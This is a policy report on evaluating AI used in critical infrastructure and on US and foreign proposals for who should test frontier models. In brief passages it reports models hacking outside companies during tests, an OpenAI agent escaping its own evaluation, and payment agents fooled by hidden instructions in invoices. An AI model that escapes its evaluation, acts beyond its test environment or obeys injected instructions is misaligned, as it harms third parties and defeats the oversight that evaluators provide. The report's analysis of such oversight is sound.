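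The AI sends its pump commands to a simple controller that enforces a few fixed rules. Whatever the AI requests, the controller starts the pumps when the tank falls to 40% and stops them at 95%. It also limits how often a pump can start, because frequent starts wear out motors and cause pressure surges that can burst old pipes. If the AI sends nothing for ten seconds, the controller switches to a preset schedule.

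The company can now make two separate claims.

| | Safety claim | Efficiency claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tank stays between 40% and 95% full as long as the pumps work | The AI saves about $20,000 a year |
| Basis | The controller, the level sensor and enough pumping capacity | The AI's forecasts and schedules |
| Evidence | Tests of every rule while the AI sends the worst possible commands | A comparison with the old schedule over several seasons |
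| Result if the claim is false | Dry taps or a flooded street | A higher electricity bill |
| After an update to the AI | Still holds if the controller is unchanged | Needs new evidence |

The company can test the controller thoroughly because it is simple. Suppose its inputs are the tank level (low, normal or high), whether the sensor is working, and the four on/off combinations of two pumps. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 situations. An engineer could try them all in an afternoon, then check the timing rules. The hospital can't test its letter-drafting tool this way because nobody can list every possible patient record.

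The company chose the 40% limit to give its staff time to respond to a breakdown. At the busiest time of day, the town uses 400 cubic metres an hour. If all the pumps failed with the tank at 40%, the remaining 1,600 cubic metres would last four hours, and a crew needs three to bring in a mobile pump. Raising the limit to 50% would add another hour, but would leave 400 cubic metres less room for cheap night-time water. That could cost up to $24 a day, or almost $9,000 a year. The company's engineers weigh safety against cost once, when they set the limit, and the AI can't change their decision.

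A federal evaluation of a general-purpose model would provide no support for the safety claim and very little for the efficiency claim. It could be more useful for judging whether attackers could use such a model to break into the controller and change its rules.

### How the design can fail

The limits can become wrong as the town grows. If it comes to use 600 cubic metres in the busiest hour, the reserve of 1,600 will last only two hours and 40 minutes, less than the crew needs. The engineers may also have overlooked a danger. For instance, if the AI always keeps the tank nearly full, the water stays there longer and loses more of its chlorine, even though the level is within the limits.

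Bad sensor data can cause both the AI and the controller to fail. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 70% while the pumps are off. The AI leaves them off, the controller doesn't overrule it, and at 400 cubic metres an hour the tank is empty in seven hours. A second sensor of a different type would help, and so would a simple calculation. If 400 cubic metres leave the tank in an hour and none enter, the level should fall by ten percentage points, so a reading that doesn't change must be wrong. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses.

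Both problems occurred at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, where automatic pumps filled a reservoir on top of a mountain. The main level sensors had come loose and read too low, and the backup sensors, which should have stopped the pumps, sat higher than the lowest part of the wall. In December 2005 water ran over the top, the wall collapsed, and more than a billion gallons rushed down the mountain and swept away a family of five, who all survived. The plant's controls were simple and used no AI, but even simple controls can fail if their limits and sensors are wrong.

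The last safeguard is a crew that can run the plant by hand. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers still had water. A company that has used an AI scheduler for ten years might have nobody left who can run the plant manually.

RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes a national program of paid training places, incentives for experienced workers to stay, written procedures, and a reserve pool whose members take part in drills. It cites the start of the pandemic, when states had to call back retired programmers to keep unemployment payments going because few younger ones knew the old language COBOL. RAND accepts that such a reserve looks wasteful until someone needs it. The water company could start more cheaply by running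 its pumps by hand one day a month. This would cost $54 in lost savings each time, or about $650 a year, plus the crew's time.

Even if every plant gets this right, local limits can't prevent problems that many plants cause together. Suppose 500 water companies on the same regional grid buy the same scheduler, and each has half a megawatt of pumps. If the price of electricity drops at 10 p.m. and all the schedulers turn the pumps on at once, demand will jump by 250 megawatts within seconds. Every tank would be within its limits, and no water company would see anything wrong.

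To prepare for this, someone has to know which companies use the same product. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a joint project with the British AI institute to monitor how AI affects the resilience of sectors such as energy and water. It will track how much companies use AI, where weaknesses come from (such as dependence on one supplier or the loss of skills), and how well companies are prepared. This work is very different from testing a model, and the American institute does not appear to have a similar project.

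### AI as critical infrastructure

Electricity, water and telecommunications companies increasingly use AI, and the data centres that run AI also depend on their services. After a blackout, for example, a power company might want AI to help plan the restart, but the data centre running the model may have lost power or its connection.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on December 3, argues that companies are adding AI to critical systems faster than they are learning to manage the risks. It draws on a year of study and on earlier changes in technology. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. More recently, failures at large cloud companies have shown the risk of having many services depend on a few suppliers. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers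 gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in when it fails.

They recommend managing AI with the established practices for bringing risky technology into critical systems, starting now. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so they can afford to make it resilient, and changes will cost much more once other systems depend on it. The comparison with the internet is a good argument for starting early. It applies most strongly to companies that scrap their old controls or lose the staff who know how to use them. The water company could remove its pump scheduler in a day if it kept the controller and the preset schedule.

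Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and wants the president to make AI itself the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, AI chips and the services that deliver models to users. The non-profit applies a four-part test that CISA has proposed:

- The sector consists of assets, systems or networks with common functions.
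- Its disruption would do severe damage to security, the economy, or public health and safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

The best argument for passing the second part is that many products rely on a few models, so a single flaw could affect hospitals, banks and utilities on the same day. The third part is more debatable because Executive Order 14409 already gives several agencies roles in AI security, though the arrangements are mostly voluntary and focus on hacking.

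Critical infrastructure status would give AI companies access to often free government help, including security software, incident response and threat information. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the non-profit wants CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to working across agencies. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the most advanced models will probably be covered one day, but perhaps as part of an existing sector such as information technology. He also expects agencies to fight over who is in charge.

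SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designation but warns against using it as a "regulatory hammer". That risk seems small, because water has been a critical sector for more than 20 years and CISA still can't order a private water company to change a password. A more realistic benefit of designation would be a record of which companies depend on which models, so that the government would know whom to warn when a model failed.

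### NIST's centre with MITRE

NIST is also paying for work on AI as a defence. In December 2025 it awarded $20 million to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, to set up two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. According to MITRE (2025), the second centre will detect threats in real time, automate responses, predict failures and analyse data for new risks. CyberScoop reported that it will focus on industries such as water, electricity and internet services, and a NIST spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the work would include pilot tests. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI, and would carry out two of its efforts through the centres.

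Industry groups want more of this kind of help. The OT Cyber Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The paper reports that attackers already use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers, and it makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, some of them on using AI to defend operational technology.

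But a defensive agent is also AI inside a plant, and it can do damage by overreacting. If it disconnects a computer in response to a suspected attack, it could cut operators off from the pumps during an emergency. As with the pump scheduler, a simple, separate device could limit the agent's actions, allowing it to block office laptops but never the link between a controller and its sensors.

NIST wants the centres to promote the adoption of AI tools and to develop ways of evaluating them. Doing both gives the evaluators access to real plants, which the federal institute's testers mostly lack. However, utilities would learn most from pilot projects that went wrong, and a centre that has to promote adoption has less reason to publish those.

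## Who should do the evaluating

Almost everyone in the American debate about AI wants someone other than the developer to test the most capable models, but they disagree about who. Some would strengthen the federal institute so that it can test models for every agency. Others want the FDA, the banking supervisors and other sector regulators to hire their own specialists. Still others prefer private evaluators, and some would create a new regulator for AI.

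A useful evaluator needs access to the models, knowledge of the sector, independence from industry and politicians, and enough money and staff to keep up. No American body has all of these today.

### One expert federal evaluator

One reason to have a single evaluator is that few experts can test a leading model well, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. Hospitals, banks and utilities use products built on the same few models, so it would be wasteful for each regulator to test those models separately. Developers are also more likely to trust one agency than ten with an unreleased model. The case for a single evaluator depends on the assumption that its results will reach the regulators who need them.

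Two think tanks make this case. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged institute with special hiring powers and separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. The Institute for Progress worked out in May 2026 what the institute's existing tasks would cost.

| Budget | Per year | What it pays for |
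|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million | The institute as it was: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | The existing work, plus faster tests of new models and more study of Chinese ones |
| "Limited" institute | $26 million | Core evaluations and basic standards, with little outside contact |
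| "Equipped" institute | $84 million | All the tasks the government has given it |

The think tank puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the institute spent nothing on computing, managers or contractors. Most of the tasks in the $84 million estimate concern national security and competition, so regular tests on medical records or loan files would probably cost extra.

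Congress does not appear to have provided the increase. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and late in 2026 the Associated Press put the institute's budget at $10 million, the amount that remains without the loan. A House draft from June would have authorised $100 million a year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

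The best evidence for a central evaluator is work like the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, which any hospital could read but none could have produced. The main weakness of a central evaluator is that its results don't reach the regulators. In March 2026 the members of the institute's TRAINS Taskforce came from Homeland Security, Energy, the Pentagon, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. NIST described one of the taskforce's goals as giving findings to "key partners in the USG national security community", which doesn't include the FDA or the banking supervisors.

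This would be fairly cheap to fix. The institute could invite regulators to join the taskforce, and regulators could pay for the tests they need. The Institute for Progress notes that the Economy Act already lets agencies buy evaluation work from the institute. For example, the OCC could pay the institute to measure how often hidden instructions in an invoice fool the models behind banks' payment agents. The think tank considers such purchases a stopgap that would not be enough even for its "limited" institute.

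Compulsory testing would still require funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that the institute has the capacity to run the tests. If five developers each planned to release a model in the same month and the institute could test only two, the government would have to delay the other three or allow their release without testing.

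### Promoting American AI and judging it

The institute's mandate makes its independence harder to defend. According to NIST's March briefing, one of the institute's aims is to shape "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". If the institute found that a leading American model was easy to hijack, publishing the result would help every hospital and bank that uses the model, but it would also give foreign competitors a sales argument.

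Congress has separated promotion from safety regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a new commission. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission. Bias in the institute would do less direct harm than bias in those agencies, because the institute can only measure and they could license. But a regulator that relied on the institute's measurements could not correct for a bias it didn't know about.

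The DeepSeek report is mildly reassuring. The institute chose its benchmarks in advance and reported that the Chinese model was cheaper than its American rival on most of them. A better test would be how it handles unfavorable findings about an American model. In late 2024, under its earlier mandate, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the mandate changed, its best-known reports have been about Chinese models. That may simply be because it tests American developers' unreleased models in confidence.

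A body that promotes American AI can probably measure it honestly if the body sets its methods in advance and lets others check them. It is less suited to deciding which results the public sees. The government could remove that choice by requiring the body to publish a short notice after every completed test, whatever the result.

Politics is the harder problem. The White House has paused the institute's public reports once. The June draft would have put the institute's director under the Commerce Secretary, whose job includes promoting American exports. A fixed term for the director and a guaranteed budget would help more than renaming the institute again.

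### Specialists inside each regulator

Supporters of evaluation by existing sector regulators think how an AI system is used matters more than the model. A bank examiner knows what a bad loan looks like, can demand the bank's records and can act on what they show. A separate evaluator would have to learn about lending and then persuade the examiner to act. The American banking agencies broadly take this view when they treat AI as one more risk for a bank to manage, and Britain adopted this approach as national policy in 2023.

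This works for the bank's fraud model, for example. Bank staff can count how many frauds reach the top 400 payments, and an examiner who understands fraud can tell whether they counted honestly. Neither needs access to a general-purpose model before its release.

Having the regulator do the evaluating works less well when the fault may lie deep in the technology. In 2010, after drivers reported Toyotas speeding up by themselves, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked NASA engineers to examine the cars' software and electronics because it had too few specialists of its own. NASA took about ten months and found no electronic fault that would explain the dangerous cases. The regulator could use the findings because they answered a question it had asked, but it still needed someone who knew enough to ask that question.

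A full evaluation team in every agency would be expensive. If six regulators each hired ten technical specialists at $350,000 a person, they would spend $21 million a year, more than the institute's whole budget, and they would compete for the same people. Each team would also need access to the models, and a developer that tolerates one federal tester might refuse to work with seven.

Sector regulators are not automatically independent either. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied up to 15% of its revenue. The agency's examiners criticised the bank's mortgage lending for years, but the agency did little to stop it. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

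### Private evaluators

Private firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly. Fathom, a non-profit, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" (Capitol Releases). In this view, competition gives evaluators a reason to improve, and the government keeps them honest by deciding who may evaluate AI.

The government already depends on such firms. NIST's list of the institute's research partners includes METR, which tests AI agents; Scale AI, a data company; and SecureBio, which studies biological threats. Developers have also agreed, under their voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute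 wants audits to be compulsory for all developers of the most advanced models. Its policy director, Nat Purser, says oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

An evaluator paid by the developer it evaluates has an incentive to be lenient. A rule that the fee may not depend on the result prevents a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator still hopes to be hired again. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers. An evaluator with equal business from all five would lose a fifth of its revenue if one of them left, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided of its supervisor's revenue. A regulator could weaken this incentive by collecting the fees itself and assigning an evaluator to each developer.

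Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In a paper she co-wrote in September, she also warns that industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. Those proposals would also miss medical errors such as a forgotten allergy.

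Outside evaluators can also make a test more dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. In-house testing doesn't guarantee safety either. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both this incident and the escape of an OpenAI agent from one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A licence could at least require evaluators to meet the same security rules.

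The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch, because there are so few leading developers. That is a good argument for models but a much weaker one for deployed systems. The FDA's list alone has more than 1,600 AI devices, and no federal laboratory could test each of them in every hospital that uses it. Private evaluators therefore seem better suited to testing products than to testing the models they run on.

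### A new AI regulator

A developer that receives a bad result from the institute can ignore it. Sector regulators can't do much about this, because none of them regulates general-purpose models. Supporters of a new regulator conclude that whoever tests the models must also be able to act on the results. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, adds that companies face a collective action problem, since none can be expected to hold back alone while its rivals race ahead. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him as also blaming "too much profit motive."

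In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding standards set by government and mandatory independent audits. Some members of Congress would go much further and create new federal bodies. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would set up a fee-funded National AI Charter Authority to manage federal testing and license smaller AI companies, while companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

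In June 2026, officials who wanted two Anthropic models taken offline used export controls, which were designed to regulate the sale of goods abroad. This supports the case for a regulator with its own powers. A law written for such cases could specify what evidence the government needs to take a model offline and how a company can appeal.

Congress could also give the power to an existing department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory tests run by the Department of Energy, which has nuclear laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by the stockbrokers it oversees. The Authority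 can fine those stockbrokers, and it answers to a federal agency.

A law can create a regulator long before that regulator is able to do its job. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises a July bill for creating the official in charge in a single line of its definitions and leaving that official to write the rules for evaluators' licences, conflicts of interest and minimum tests. A new agency would also know little about medicine or lending at first. If it approved a model, suppliers might advertise products built on it as federally approved, even though nobody had tested those products on patients.

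### Weighing the four

| | Access to models | Knowledge of the sector | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal institute | Good, while developers agree to it | Weak | Fair from industry, weak from politics | Small, but one test can serve every agency |
| Sector regulators | Good for products, poor for unreleased models | Strong | Varies with funding and law | Thinly spread |
| Private evaluators | Whatever the contract or law provides | They can hire it | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Can grow quickly |
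| New AI regulator | Strong, if the law compels developers | Weak at first | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Takes years to build |

The positions conflict less than their supporters suggest, because each suits a different part of the work. One public evaluator makes sense for a handful of models that everyone uses. Each sector regulator needs a few specialists who can read the evaluator's results and ask for better ones, but not its own laboratory. Two such specialists at each of six regulators would cost about $4 million a year. Private evaluators, preferably chosen by the regulator, could test products in hospitals and banks.

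The argument for a new regulator is mostly that it would have power over developers. A hospital group would benefit if the regulator forced a developer to fix a dangerous model, but the group would still have to count its own faulty letters.

### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, four proposals had shaped the debate about who should evaluate the most advanced models. None was law.

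| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised in November) | Private verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Private verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff placed inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
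| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model only if it poses an imminent risk of a very large disaster |

The first three would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because the government would test models itself, including before a company uses them internally. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and DeepSeek's model was only eight months behind the American leaders.

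The proposals give the federal institute different roles. The June draft would have had it certify the private evaluators, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The SAFE AI Act would make the institute close to a regulator, with the power to limit how fast a company's models improve. A fourth proposal, from the House Science Committee (2026), would write the institute into law under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

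Anthropic's draft is the most favourable to developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it might foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. It could not block a model for giving hospital patients wrong doses, regardless of how many died.

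Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a tougher proposal in which government bodies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

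All four proposals target developers, so they appear to leave the powers of the FDA and the banking supervisors unchanged, and they don't seem to give those regulators much new information. The June draft named some of the agencies the institute would work with, including the Pentagon and the departments of Energy, Justice and Homeland Security, and covered the rest with the words "as appropriate". If a private evaluator found that a model followed hidden instructions in invoices, it would report to the developer or the Commerce Department, and a bank examiner might never hear of it. One more clause would be enough to require that relevant findings be passed to sector regulators.

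Any bill not passed by early January has to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers. They have not settled who will handle AI. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

### Britain

Britain has the arrangement many Americans want, a well-funded evaluator alongside specialised regulators. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has about eight times the American institute's budget and no power to regulate. In a policy paper that year, the government left the regulation of AI to existing bodies, such as the medicines regulator and the financial supervisors. In 2024 it gave those bodies £10 million to build their knowledge of AI, a tenth of what it had spent launching the institute's predecessor.

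The medicines regulator runs a trial scheme, the AI Airlock, in which it works with makers of AI devices, the health service and product certifiers on problems that existing rules handle badly. It chose five products for the first round in December 2024. One of them drafts the concluding section of radiology reports, a job much like the discharge-letter tool's. From this work, the regulator learns what evidence makers can realistically produce, and they find out what it will ask for.

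The institute was not one of the scheme's main partners, and no law requires it to send its results to the medicines regulator. Its findings appear mostly in its own publications and developers' documents. More money has led to better tests of models and more public results in Britain, but evidence about medical products still comes from a separate programme.

### The European Union

The EU has written the connection into law through its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models, including by demanding access to a model, evaluating it and fining the developer.

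In the EU, national authorities oversee most AI products. If one of them is investigating a high-risk AI system and can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. American regulators have nothing like this. The provision is new, and only an authority that is already investigating can use it, so it would not help a hospital choosing between two tools.

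In the EU, many medical devices are assessed by notified bodies, which are organisations, often private companies, that national governments have approved for this work. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The EU has since tightened its rules for notified bodies, but then had too few of them to do the work, so in 2023 it gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to complete the new assessments.

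AI adds to the workload. The AI Act was to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year because the necessary standards weren't ready. Approving private evaluators therefore won't add capacity quickly, and the evaluators also need a standard to test against.

### Canada

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, less per year than even the American institute gets. It conducts part of its research through the National Research Council, a federal science agency, and part through CIFAR, a research charity. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI across the economy lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament, so the institute has no general AI regulator to advise.

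Sector regulators have gone ahead without an AI institute. Health Canada published guidance on medical devices that use machine learning in February 2025, and since 2021 it has developed shared principles for these devices with the FDA and the British medicines regulator. The three agencies review the same kinds of product and make the same decisions, which may be why they exchange ideas more easily than an AI institute and a regulator in the same country do.

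The Canadian banking supervisor finished new rules on model risk in September 2025, and they take effect in May 2027. The rules cover AI, including generative AI, which the American guidance of April 2026 leaves out. A Canadian bank will have to show that it understands any language model it buys, and the institute's tests could help it do so. But the rules don't depend on those tests, and the bank will have to find and explain any result it wants to use.
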